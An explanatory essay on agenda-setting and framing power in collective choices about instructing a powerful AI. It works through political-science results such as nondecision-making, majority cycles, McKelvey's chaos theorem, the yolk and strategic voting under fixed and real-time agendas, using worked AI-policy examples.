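# Who sets the question when humanity instructs AI: agenda-setting and framing power over collective choices

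## What is the power to set the question?

Agenda-setting is the part of a collective decision that comes before the vote, when somebody decides what the group will vote on, which options it may choose between, in what order the votes come and what happens if a proposal fails. Political scientists call that person or body the agenda setter and have studied the role for decades in legislatures, committees and referendums. The same role would exist under some proposals for artificial intelligence (AI), in which a system able to carry out almost any instruction does what humanity collectively chooses. Several billion people cannot simply tell such a system what they want, so a government, a company, an assembly or another piece of software has to put the choice to them in a form they can answer, and whoever does that influences the answer.

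An AI's design determines how often it needs a question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguishes a "genie", which carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next, from a "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, notes that the genie has an obvious drawback, since people have to be there to give instructions and consent to things. If the genie takes its orders from humanity as a whole, somebody must also keep turning humanity's affairs into questions.

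A sovereign's designers still have to give it objectives, even though nobody instructs it from day to day. The online essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* examines AIs that would work out what billions of people would want under idealised conditions and then combine the results. Nobody votes in such a scheme, but the designers decide what counts as an option and how the system resolves disagreement, which makes them agenda setters for a single, very long-lasting decision.

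Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would struggle to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, even if it were willing to follow them. If that is right, most voters will choose between instructions that other people wrote.

### Six levers

An agenda setter can influence the topic, the option set (the options that voters may choose between), the order of votes, the default (what happens if voters reject the proposal), the wording, and when voting ends. Real proposals in the literature on AI illustrate the topic, the option set and the default, but the other three need invented examples.

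- Topic: Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go through the stages of building an AI system and mark where the public could have a say. The earliest is whether anyone should build the system for that use at all. An organiser who opens by asking how the system should behave has already answered that question on everyone's behalf.
- Option set: *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* considers a rule under which delegates for every human may vote only for actions that leave nobody worse off. The rule sounds harmless. Among billions of people, though, any action by a powerful AI, inaction included, makes things worse for someone, so the delegates have nothing left to vote for.
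- Order: suppose an assembly takes three AI policies two at a time, with the winner of the opening vote facing the policy held back. Whoever draws up the schedule decides which policy has to survive only one vote.
- Default: in one version of "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, a delegate for each person negotiates on the assumption that chance will settle the vote. According to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, this default rewards people who want to hurt others. The rest must buy them off, and the worse the harm they would choose, the more they can demand.
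- Wording: "May the AI act in an emergency before a human approves?" and "Should humans give up their veto in an emergency?" can describe the same rule. The organiser has to print one of them.
- When voting ends: an organiser who wants to lift a pause on AI development could hold the vote every year and stop at the first yes. A vote could also hand the AI a permanent goal, after which no later majority could take it back.

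The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for winning by restructuring a choice, without persuading voters to change what they want.

### Why theorists count it as power

In 1960 the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) opens its review of the field with this sentence. Schattschneider argued that opponents rarely agree on what the issues are, because whoever defines the issues chooses which conflicts people will fight, and that choice allocates power. One of his cases was the segregated American South, where the regime kept race relations out of politics altogether, partly by frightening people away from raising the subject. People who expect severe punishment for starting a fight tend to stay silent, and outsiders can mistake their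 silence for unanimity.

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that their fellow political scientists' way of measuring power missed anyone who works to keep an issue from coming up for decision at all. Sociologists who studied American towns kept finding that a small elite ran them, while political scientists, who looked at concrete decisions, kept finding that power was widely spread. Robert Dahl, for example, had judged people's influence in New Haven, Connecticut, by how often they got an important policy adopted or vetoed somebody else's.

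Bachrach and Baratz's best example came from Dahl's own material. A citizens' commission in New Haven had never vetoed a proposal by the mayor, Richard Lee, and Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Dahl also reported that Lee was very good at guessing what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz observed that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would oppose, so counting votes won and lost is not enough to determine whether the commission was weak or powerful.

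A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, named the phenomenon "nondecision-making", which meant limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They took an example from a study of a small town, given the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that few professionals held leading posts and that the town traditionally settled everything unanimously, so the grievances never came to a vote.

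Bachrach and Baratz themselves raised the obvious objection that nobody can observe a nondecision, because it did not happen. They answered that a researcher can still observe the submerged grievance and the rules and habits that keep it submerged. Debnam (1975) remained unconvinced, arguing in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept is suggestive, but that the ordinary study of decisions can do everything the concept asks for, and that the concept fails to separate issues that somebody covertly suppresses from issues that a general bias keeps down.

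That is a fair complaint about small-town politics, but it probably applies less to a formal vote put to humanity, because a drafting committee that strikes out an option leaves behind drafts, minutes and rejected submissions. If the committee publishes them, outsiders can tell whether a missing option was suppressed or nobody thought of it.

Bachrach and Baratz say that A has power over B only if B understands what A demands and gives way for fear of a penalty. If B never notices the demand, they call it manipulation, which they class with force. By that definition, an agenda setter who steers voters without their noticing has no power over them, which is odd. Formal theorists use the word "power" more loosely. As Carpenter explains, they often treat agenda-setting as just the power to initiate a proposal on which others will vote. This power does not depend on whether the voters feel threatened.

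Dahl later made control of the agenda one of the tests of democracy. *On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) imagines an association whose members want a constitution that treats them as political equals. They need equal chances to make their views known, equal votes and equal chances to learn about the alternatives. A few members, who think the largest property owners should always prevail, accept these conditions but add a clause. It says that the general meeting may discuss and vote only on matters that an executive committee has put on the agenda, and that only the largest property owners may sit on the committee. Votes would still be equal and debate open, but the association would never act against the owners' interests, because the committee would never put a proposal to do so on the agenda.

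Dahl therefore adds a fourth condition, that the members must have the exclusive opportunity to decide how matters reach the agenda and, if they choose, which matters do. This means the process "is never closed", because members can always reopen a policy. A committee can still draft the questions, so long as the members keep final control. A fifth condition extends these rights to all, or nearly all, adult permanent residents.

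Dahl was writing about associations and states, but his argument applies to AI with little change. If an AI company were in the property owners' place, every adult on Earth could have an equal vote, a fair hearing and good information, and the company would still never face an instruction it disliked. A vote that gave an AI a permanent goal would fail the same condition for a different reason, since it would close the process permanently.

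*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) also warns that a democratic approach to choosing an AI's values may be democratic in name only, depending on the procedure that turns public input into constraints on the system. The paper discusses three current methods: crowdsourced moral judgements, training on people's ratings of a model's answers, and training against a written list of principles. It argues that all three are compatible with rule by experts as well as rule by the public. With crowdsourcing and ratings, for instance, either group could decide what the input should be, so asking many people for their judgements does not settle who chose what to ask them.

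Carpenter complains that democratic theory has made little use of these arguments, even though they have been around for a long time. From the 1970s, research on agendas drifted from the study of power towards decision-making, while democratic theorists turned to deliberation, feminism and republican ideas of freedom. Little work joined the two subjects. Carpenter thinks this neglect has also narrowed the word "agenda", which often means only the final menu of options. A fuller account would include what Carpenter calls the shortlist of the possible. Calling a carbon tax politically impossible, whether or not that is true, takes it off the list of things people consider doing soon.

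No agenda can hold everything, and people cannot attend to every issue at once, so Carpenter does not conclude that agendas should be unlimited. James Harrington and Jean-Jacques Rousseau designed ideal republics in which the people voted on proposals that another body made. Carpenter judges a working agenda by how far it is from the one people want, whether the people it leaves out can contest it, and whether the gap lasts.

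### Three voters and three policies

A small example shows how much the order of votes alone can do. Three voters must choose a policy for a very powerful AI:

- A: the AI acts only on instructions from a world assembly.
- B: each country instructs the AI within its own territory.
- C: the AI stays switched off for ten years.

Voter 1 wants to use the AI under common control and ranks the policies A, B, C. Voter 2 wants national control and fears a world assembly more than a delay, and so ranks them B, C, A. Voter 3 would rather wait but prefers common control to national control if the AI must run, and so ranks them C, A, B.

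The majority relation shows which option in each pair would win a vote between the two. Here A beats B with the support of voters 1 and 3, B beats C with voters 1 and 2, and C beats A with voters 2 and 3. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a loop, which theorists call a majority cycle.

Now suppose the voters are sincere, meaning that in each vote they back the option they prefer without thinking about later votes. The agenda setter picks two policies for the first vote, and the winner faces the third.

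| Opening vote | Winner | Final vote | Policy elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

An agenda setter who wants the world assembly (A) holds it back until the final vote, and one who wants the AI switched off (C) does the same with that option. Any of the three policies can win this way, even though no voter changes a ranking and every vote is a fair two-to-one majority. Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem extends the result to policies that vary along several dimensions, where an agenda setter can bring about a far wider range of outcomes.

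The trick depends on the cycle. Suppose voter 3 comes to distrust the world assembly more than national control and now ranks the policies C, B, A. B then beats both A and C one-on-one. An option that beats every other option this way is called a Condorcet winner, and if everyone votes sincerely, B now wins under all three schedules. The agenda setter can no longer change the result by reordering the votes, but can still change it by leaving B off the ballot, in which case C beats A by two votes to one.

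A Condorcet winner can also be an appalling policy. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a hypothetical 51 per cent majority who agree about everything and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. Hurting them then beats every alternative, so an AI bound to pick the Condorcet winner would do it. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would not risk a civil war to get its way, but a sufficiently powerful AI removes that risk. An agenda setter who kept the option off the ballot would override the majority and protect nearly half of humanity. Carpenter suggests that a democratic agenda might exclude some popular proposals that would oppress a minority.

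## How can the order of votes decide the outcome?

The agenda setter in the world-assembly example could only choose among three policies, but most policies come in degrees. For example, people could give an AI more or less freedom to act without asking, and have it spend more or less of its capacity on future generations. When a policy can take any value on two such scales, an agenda setter who faces sincere voters can almost always find a series of majority votes that leads from the default to any other policy, even one that every voter thinks is worse.

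### Policies as points

Political scientists study this with the spatial model. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) describes a policy as a point in a space with one dimension per issue, and each voter has an ideal point in that space. In the simplest version, a voter prefers whichever of two policies is closer to their ideal point in a straight line. This is a strong assumption, because it means the voter cares about every issue equally and dislikes too much of something exactly as much as too little. Later theorists did not rely on it.

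Suppose five voters, ordered from most cautious to boldest, disagree only about how much an AI may do unasked. The third voter's ideal policy beats any other in a majority vote. The third voter and the two bolder ones would vote against anything more cautious, and the third voter and the two more cautious ones would vote against anything bolder. This is Duncan Black's median voter theorem of 1948, which assumes only that each voter likes a policy less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. On a single issue, an odd number of such voters always has a Condorcet winner, a policy that beats every other one head-to-head, so an agenda setter who puts policies to a vote two at a time gains nothing by changing the order.

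### Plott's condition

With two issues and an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it. A median line is a straight line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If a policy lies to one side of such a line, the voters whose ideal points are on the line or beyond it form a majority, and they would all prefer the point on the line nearest to the policy.

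Charles Plott showed in 1967 that strict conditions must hold before a policy is safe from defeat by any alternative in a majority vote. One voter's ideal point has to be exactly at the policy, and the other voters have to form pairs whose ideal points lie on opposite sides of it, on a straight line through it.

Suppose five voters, who each prefer the policy closest to their own position, are at (0, 0), (3, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −5). The last four form two pairs on opposite sides of the origin, so no policy beats (0, 0). If the voter at (0, 2) moves to (0.5, 2), the policy (0.2, −0.02) is closer than (0, 0) to that voter and to the voters at (3, 0) and (0, −5), so it wins by three votes to two. No other policy is unbeaten either, so a small change in one voter's position has left the group without a Condorcet winner.

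Adding voters does not make the symmetry easier to achieve. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extends the condition to an electorate so large that its ideal points form a continuous spread. For every wedge with its tip at the policy, the share of voters who want to move into that wedge must equal the share who want to move into the opposite one. There is no reason to expect opinion about AI to balance like that.

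Schofield's *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983) shows that, for almost any pattern of preferences, majority rule has no stable policy when an odd number of voters decide two or more issues, or when an even number decide three or more.

If a stable policy exists, it limits the agenda setter because no majority will vote to leave it. An odd number of voters will choose it over any other policy in a single vote. With an even number, at least one other policy can avoid losing to it in a single vote, but Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) proved in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that some finite series of majority votes still leads to the stable policy from any starting policy. Their proof covers four or more voters who each prefer policies closer to their ideal in straight-line distance.

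### McKelvey's theorem

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that none of this mattered much, because majority cycles would stay within a small region of the policy space. His article relied on illustrations, as Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* recounts, and it prompted Richard McKelvey to look for a general result. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proved that some finite series of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, if no policy is unbeatable and voters compare policies on two or more issues by their straight-line distance from the voter's ideal.

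An example with three voters is enough to show how. The horizontal scale measures the AI's freedom to act unasked, and the vertical scale measures the effort it devotes to future generations. Voter A's ideal point is (0, 0), B's is (4, 0) and C's is (2, 3.46), forming an equilateral triangle. Zero on each scale is the amount A wants, so a negative number means less than that. The default is (2, 1.15), the middle of the triangle and an obvious compromise.

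The agenda setter makes three proposals in turn, and each goes to a vote against the winner of the previous vote. The Pythagorean theorem gives the distance between a voter and an option. For example, A is √(2² + 1.15²) = 2.31 from the default and √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 from the first proposal, so A votes for the proposal, which is closer.

| Policy | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Who votes for it |
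|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (2, 1.15) | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | |
| (2, −1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.46 | A and B |
| (−1.7, 1.2) | 2.08 | 5.82 | 4.34 | A and C |
| (5.6, 5.3) | 7.71 | 5.54 | 4.04 | B and C |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, but all three voters end up further from their ideal points than they started, and A's distance more than triples.

The agenda setter finds these proposals by reflecting the current position across one side of the triangle at a time. Each side is a median line, because two voters stand on it and only one stands off it. Reflecting the default across the side between A and B gives (2, −1.15). A and B are exactly as far from this mirror image as from the default, and any point between the two positions is closer to both voters than the default is. The agenda setter therefore proposes (2, −1), just short of the mirror image. The second round uses the side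 between A and C, and the last uses the side between B and C. In every round, the two voters on the line gain a little and the third loses a lot. *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, an online explainer, uses the same method to build a path for five voters.

If a fourth vote put the default against (5.6, 5.3), all three voters would choose the default, undoing the earlier votes. The four policies form a majority cycle, so the agenda setter gets the bad outcome only by ending the voting after the third vote.

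An agenda setter is more likely to share A's tastes and want (0, 0) than to want a policy that everyone dislikes. In a direct vote against the default, (0, 0) loses because B and C are each about 4 away from it but only 2.31 away from the default. But suppose the agenda setter first gets (2, −1) adopted with the votes of A and B. C is now 4.46 away from the policy in force and will accept (0, 0), which is 4.00 away, so A and C outvote B. The only purpose of adopting (2, −1) was to make C unhappy enough to accept (0, 0), and the two votes together moved the group from an even compromise to exactly what A wanted.

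Miller's version of the general proof uses the same folds. If every policy can be beaten, the median lines do not all meet at one point, and three of them form a triangle around the middle of the electorate. Wherever the current policy is, folding along one of those three lines gives a mirror image further from the middle, and a majority will vote for a point just short of that image. The agenda setter repeats this until the policy is very far from the middle. Any policy sufficiently closer to the middle would then win a straight vote, so the agenda setter finishes by proposing the policy they want.

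The result does not depend much on straight-line preferences. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) assumes only that voters' preferences change without sudden jumps and that no two voters' preferences coincide in any neighbourhood of the space. The result also extends beyond one person, one vote to any rule under which, however the voters split into two camps, one of the camps can decide. It would cover a world assembly that weighted countries' votes by population, if the weights ruled out ties.

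Miller points out that McKelvey's theorem and Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem, which writers often confuse, concern different kinds of path. McKelvey's agenda setter has to jump across median lines. Schofield asked what happens if policy can change only by tiny steps. With two issues, such a path essentially cannot leave the region where any change that helps one voter hurts another, which in the example is the triangle.

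That protection disappears as issues are added. Schofield found in 1983 that with four or more issues, or five or more if the number of voters is even, a majority path connects practically any two policies. Instructions to a very powerful AI would surely touch on more than five issues. A rule allowing only small amendments would slow an agenda setter down, but in principle the setter could still reach practically any policy.

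### What the theorem assumes

McKelvey's agenda setter works under very favourable conditions. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) discuss these conditions in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, and note that McKelvey had recognised most of them without exploring their implications.

- One agenda setter chooses every proposal, and each vote is a simple majority choice between two policies. Nobody else can propose going back.
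- Voters are sincere. In the triangle, A helps to pass the first two proposals and then suffers most from the third. Strategic voters would be harder to lead.
- The agenda setter knows everyone's preferences. If C's ideal point were somewhat higher or lower than the agenda setter believed, a proposal that stops just short of the mirror image could fail.
- Voters act on very small differences. The first proposal brings A and B only 0.07 closer to their ideal points. If they preferred to leave things alone for so small a gain, the path would end before it began.
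- The default enters the voting first. British and American parliamentary procedure normally brings it in last, so that whatever survives has to beat it. Under that rule (5.6, 5.3) would lose by three votes to none.
- There are enough rounds, and no limit on how far one proposal may be from the last.

The result is widely known as the chaos theorem, a name that has misled people. Law & Liberty complains that readers, including academics, take it to mean that policy under majority rule will change unpredictably. McKelvey proved only that a path exists. Whether anyone takes it depends on who makes the proposals. An agenda setter who takes it has a particular outcome in mind, so the result would be quite predictable to anyone who knew what that person wanted. If different people make proposals in turn, they will usually try to move policy in different directions.

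Political scientists argued for years about what the theorems implied. By 1980, Fiorina and Shepsle had reported in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* that some scholars thought the theorems ruled out a science of politics, while others took a calmer view. The calmer view looks better now. Miller observes that actual political processes appear quite predictable and stable, and much later theory tries to explain why. No theorem about possible paths can show how often majority cycles occur in real votes.

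### The flying club

Plott also studied agendas in practice, with Michael Levine. Both belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft. Discussion had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those that remained. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and, as they write in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978), an opportunity to shape the agenda.

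A club choosing among several hundred possible aircraft fleets can't vote on them two at a time in one evening, so someone has to sort them into groups and let each vote eliminate a whole group. The club might first decide how many aircraft to own and then which models, or the reverse. In their working paper *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975), Levine and Plott proposed a theory of how such groupings affect the result, turned it into a mathematical model, applied it to a real decision, and then ran several series of experiments.

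They concluded that the grouping strongly influences what a group chooses, and that the influence is regular enough to model. It seemed to them that, in some circumstances, a person could control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, but they did not yet know how wide that range of circumstances was. The experiments matter because we cannot tell from one meeting of one club what the same members would have chosen under a different agenda.

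The three AI policies from the earlier example show why grouping can affect the outcome more than ordering can. In one version, national control (B) beat both the world assembly (A) and the ten-year switch-off (C). Voter 1 ranked the policies A, B, C, voter 2 ranked them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranked them C, B, A.

Now suppose the organiser opens with "national control, yes or no?" and, if a majority says no, lets the voters choose between the other two policies. A sincere voter says no if their favourite policy is still to come, so voters 1 and 3 both say no. The final vote is between A and C, and C wins with the support of voters 2 and 3. The AI stays off for ten years, even though voters 1 and 2 both preferred national control. The organiser got this result without removing any policy from the ballot and without relying on a majority cycle.

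Parliaments do vote in this way. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) examines the "successive procedure", under which members accept or reject the options one by one, and notes that with sincere voters a Condorcet winner is sure to win only if it is one of the last two options considered. For both this procedure and the pairwise one, a computer given everyone's rankings can quickly find an order that makes a chosen option win, if such an order exists, so an agenda setter with good information about the voters needs no special skill to find one.

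*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that most of the theory behind near-dictatorial agenda setters assumes people vote on options two at a time. But committees and legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other kinds of agenda. A consultation about AI probably would too, because it would have to sort thousands of possible rules into topics before anyone could vote on them.

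### Why outcomes drift towards the centre

Feld and colleagues accepted McKelvey's proof and asked how long the path would be. Their answer depends on the "yolk", McKelvey's term for the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its centre marks the middle of the electorate, as the median voter does when there is only one issue. Its radius, r, measures how far the voters are from Plott's perfect symmetry. If the symmetry is exact, all median lines meet at one point and r is zero.

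Moving a policy towards the centre is easy. Every median line crosses the yolk, so a majority always favours moving inwards from any policy outside it. One vote can move such a policy into the yolk, or to the centre itself if the policy is more than 2r away from it. An agenda setter needs at most two votes to reach any point closer to the centre than the current policy, even if people vote strategically.

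Moving outwards is slow. Suppose the current policy is at distance d from the centre of the yolk. The furthest policy that can beat it lies just short of its mirror image in some median line. Folding along that line preserves distances, so the mirror image of the policy is at distance d from the mirror image of the centre. The line passes within r of the centre, so the centre's mirror image is at most 2r from the centre itself. The new policy is therefore at most d + 2r from the centre, and a series of k votes can move the policy outwards by at most 2kr.

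In the triangle, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside, with a radius r of about 1.15. One vote can move the policy outwards by at most 2r, or about 2.3. The three proposals took it from the centre to distances of 2.15, then 3.70, then 5.49, and a single vote would have brought it back. Under the general limit, a policy could get from the centre to just under 4r in two votes, but Feld and colleagues note that it takes at least three when the voters form an equilateral triangle.

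The path also looks strange. To gain nearly 2r each time, the agenda setter has to move the policy to the far side of the yolk, and these moves get longer as the policy gets farther out. People would notice if an assembly that had just voted to give its AI far less freedom than anyone wanted were next asked to give it far more.

Feld and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule against large jumps. They set r at 1 and allowed no proposal more than 6 away from the current policy. Starting at a distance of 2 from the centre, the agenda setter can still move policy the full 2 further out. Starting at 10, it can move policy at most about 0.6 further out, and at 30 only about 0.2. Only the limit on step size restricts movement towards the centre.

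The yolk also explains why the change in the five-voter example mattered less than it seemed to. When one voter shifted from (0, 2) to (0.5, 2), the group lost its Condorcet winner, and by McKelvey's theorem an agenda setter could then lead it anywhere. But every median line still passes within 0.36 of the old stable policy, so the yolk's radius is at most 0.36. Each vote can therefore take the policy at most about 0.7 farther from the yolk's center, and an agenda setter would need a great many votes to take it far.

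### How large is the yolk?

In 1989, Feld and colleagues expected the yolk to be small in most electorates but had not shown it. Later work largely supported this for voters spread evenly around a middle. Miller reports a proof by Craig Tovey that if voters are drawn at random from a suitably centred population, the yolk's expected radius shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. In simulations with several hundred voters, the radius was about a quarter of its size in most small groups, and it then fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of voters.

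If that rule held for five billion adults, the yolk would be more than 3,000 times narrower than in one of Miller's examples, which has 435 voters. An agenda setter would need an impractically large number of successive votes to move such an electorate to an extreme outcome. This may be the best reason to doubt that McKelvey's theorem, taken alone, would matter much in a vote of all humanity.

But this reassurance depends on how opinions are distributed, and a large population does not guarantee the right distribution. If each voter in the triangle were replaced by a bloc of more than a billion people who all agreed with one another, every vote in the table would come out as before, by about two to one, and the yolk would be the same size. No real bloc agrees that perfectly, but the closer a population comes to being divided into a few like-minded blocs of similar size, none of them a majority,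 the more the agenda setter can influence the outcome.

Miller describes 435 voters in two clusters, with 218 on the left and 217 on the right, much like the recent US House of Representatives. The yolk is much larger than it would be if the voters were evenly spread, and it sits against the inner edge of the majority cluster. If one voter moves from the left cluster to the right, the yolk flips to the inner edge of the right cluster.

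When one voter can change the outcome, people have reason to fight over who gets to vote, and a group can put that question to a vote too. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (Lageschulte and Nishimura, 2026) models electorates that vote on their own membership. It uses the centre of the yolk to represent the policy an electorate would end up with, and assumes that members support a change of membership if it brings that policy closer to their own ideal points. With one issue and a median policy, no proposal to change the electorate can win. With two issues, such votes can run in cycles of any length, and for every reasonable way of turning ideal points into a policy, there is some population that would vote to change its own membership. For an AI that answers to humanity, somebody would have to decide whether children, prisoners or future generations count, and an agenda setter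 could exploit the order of votes on those questions too.

### Rules that shorten the agenda setter's reach

Kenneth Shepsle showed in 1979 that voting on one issue at a time produces a stable result even without Plott's symmetry, because each issue taken alone has a median voter. In the triangle, the median is 2 on the horizontal scale and 0 on the vertical scale, so the group ends up at (2, 0), halfway between A and B. No proposal that changes only one issue can defeat that outcome.

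The power then passes to whoever defines the issues. Miller notes that the outcome changes if somebody rotates the axes. Suppose the organiser combines freedom and future generations into two new questions, one of which runs along the side of the triangle between A and C. With the same ideal points, the voters now settle at about (1, 1.73), halfway between A and C, which leaves out B, who had been part of the earlier compromise. Neither set of questions is more natural, and an organiser could defend either as a tidy way to divide the subject.

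A group can also require more than a simple majority. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that with m issues, some policy is always unbeatable if a proposal needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. With two issues that means more than two-thirds, which would have blocked all three proposals in the triangle. With ten issues it means more than 90 per cent. These thresholds cover the worst case, and a much lower one is often enough. In Miller's examples with 435 voters, where a simple majority is 218, an unbeatable policy exists once a proposal needs 230 votes, in both the polarised electorate and the evenly spread one.

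The drawback of a demanding voting rule is that it makes many policies unbeatable at once, so the group keeps whichever of them it started with. An agenda setter who can no longer steer the votes may still get much of what they want by choosing the starting policy.

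## Can voters protect themselves by thinking ahead?

McKelvey's theorem assumes sincere voters. In the triangle of voters A, B and C, the agenda setter reached A's ideal policy, (0, 0), by first getting A and B to adopt (2, −1). If B had thought ahead, B would have seen that (2, −1) would lose to (0, 0) in the next vote, but that the default would beat (0, 0). B would then have voted against (2, −1), despite slightly preferring it to the default, and the plan would have failed.

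Strategic voters work out in every vote what the final outcome will be if the proposal passes and if it fails, and they vote for the outcome they prefer. In the 1980s political scientists proved that such voters are much harder for an agenda setter to steer, as long as the whole agenda is announced in advance.

### What a fixed agenda can reach

*Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast, 1981) studied majority rule when everybody votes strategically, and concluded that how an agenda is built limits what a majority can choose. Feld and colleagues explain Shepsle and Weingast's best-known result, published in 1984, as showing that no fixed agenda can lead strategic voters to a policy that the default covers.

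Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. In the triangle, the default (2, 1.15) covers (5.6, 5.3), the policy that left all three voters worse off. Since everyone prefers the default to (5.6, 5.3), any majority that prefers a third policy to the default must also prefer it to (5.6, 5.3). The same reasoning applies to any policy that every voter ranks below the default, so strategic voters who face a fixed agenda can never end up with such a policy.

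*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof of the general result. With a fixed agenda, everyone can work out beforehand where the voting will end if a given proposal passes. Suppose the agenda ends in some policy p. Then p must beat every other outcome that passing a proposal would have produced, or a majority would have passed that proposal. If the default covered p, it would beat p and everything p beats. A majority would then do best by rejecting every proposal, and the voting would end in the default instead of p.

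This protection has gaps. The default does not cover (0, 0), so an agenda setter who wants that policy can get it by reversing the order of the two proposals, announcing a vote on (0, 0) and then one on (2, −1). In the second vote, (2, −1) will beat the default if voters have rejected (0, 0), but will lose to (0, 0) if they have accepted it. The first vote is therefore a choice between (0, 0) and (2, −1), and A and C choose (0, 0). C would much rather keep the default, but the second vote rules that out.

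Ali and colleagues show that when voters are strategic, a fixed agenda of any length can reach only the outcomes an agenda setter could reach in two votes with sincere voters. Feld and colleagues show that each such vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the middle of the electorate, where r is the radius of the yolk. A fixed agenda can therefore take strategic voters at most 4r further from the middle, which is a very small distance if the voters largely agree with one another.

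### Proposals made one at a time

A committee chair often decides what to propose next only after seeing how the last vote went. Feld and colleagues thought voters would then have "no real alternative but to vote sincerely", because they would not know the next proposal. Ali and colleagues assume that voters know what the agenda setter wants and can therefore predict each proposal.

In a model of real-time agenda control, the agenda setter makes one proposal per round, and a majority chooses between it and the current default. The winner becomes the default for the next round, and the group adopts the winner of the final round. Everyone knows how many rounds there will be. The agenda setter can adapt each proposal to the situation but cannot make binding promises about later ones, so it was not obvious in advance whether they would have more or less power than with a fixed agenda.

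Ali and colleagues begin with an example. An agenda setter who has no vote ranks four policies w, x, y, z, and the default is z, the one they like least. The three voters rank the policies as follows:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

All three voters prefer z to w. In votes between two policies, y beats z, x beats y, and w beats x, but z beats both w and x, and y beats w. The default z covers w because the only policy that beats z is y, which also beats w. The agenda setter therefore cannot get w with a fixed agenda. The best they can get is x, by announcing a vote on x followed by one on y.

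An agenda setter with real-time control can get w in three rounds. To see why, we have to work backwards from the last vote, a method game theorists call backward induction.

In the last round, the agenda setter proposes the policy they like best among those that can pass. They propose y if the default is still z, x if the default is y, and w if the default is x. If the default is w, it stays, because the agenda setter likes no policy better.

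Now suppose two rounds are left, the default is z, and the agenda setter proposes y. If y passes, the last round will replace it with x. If y fails, the last round will replace z with y. The voters are therefore choosing between x and y, and voters 1 and 2 choose x by voting for y.

With three rounds left, the agenda setter again proposes y. If it fails, the group will be at z with two rounds to go, which leads to x. If it passes, the group will be at y, and the agenda setter will then propose x. Voters know that passing x at that point leads to w and rejecting it leads to x. A majority prefers w, so they pass it. The opening vote is therefore a choice between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 choose w.

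| Current default | Outcome with one round left | Outcome with two rounds left | Outcome with three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| z | y | x | w |

The votes look strange. In the first round, voter 1 votes for y, their least favourite policy, over z, their favourite. In the second, voter 3 also votes for their least favourite policy, x, over their favourite, y. Neither has made a mistake, because in every round both voters expect to get x if the proposal fails, and both prefer w to x.

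Since everyone prefers z to w, the voters would all gain by rejecting the three proposals. But if z remained until the last round, the agenda setter would propose y, and voters 2 and 3 would vote for it. Voter 1 knows this and so has no reason to hold out for z. The voters can foresee all this and still end up with w, because none of them can commit to how they will vote later. Ali and colleagues leave open how far voters could defend themselves by forming blocs.

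The agenda setter could also propose w in the opening round, without going through y and x first. Voters 1 and 3 would accept it at once to avoid x. A policy that every voter likes less than the default can therefore pass in a single vote, with no series of strange proposals for people to notice. Anyone who looked only at the result would probably conclude that a majority wanted it.

### When the agenda setter can dictate

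Ali and colleagues call a choice "manipulable" if, for every policy other than the agenda setter's favourite, there is another policy that both the agenda setter and a majority of voters prefer to it. Their main theorem is that, given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets their favourite policy from every possible default if and only if the choice is manipulable. If the list of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, one fewer round than the number of policies is enough. When policies vary continuously, the agenda setter gets as close as they like to their favourite.

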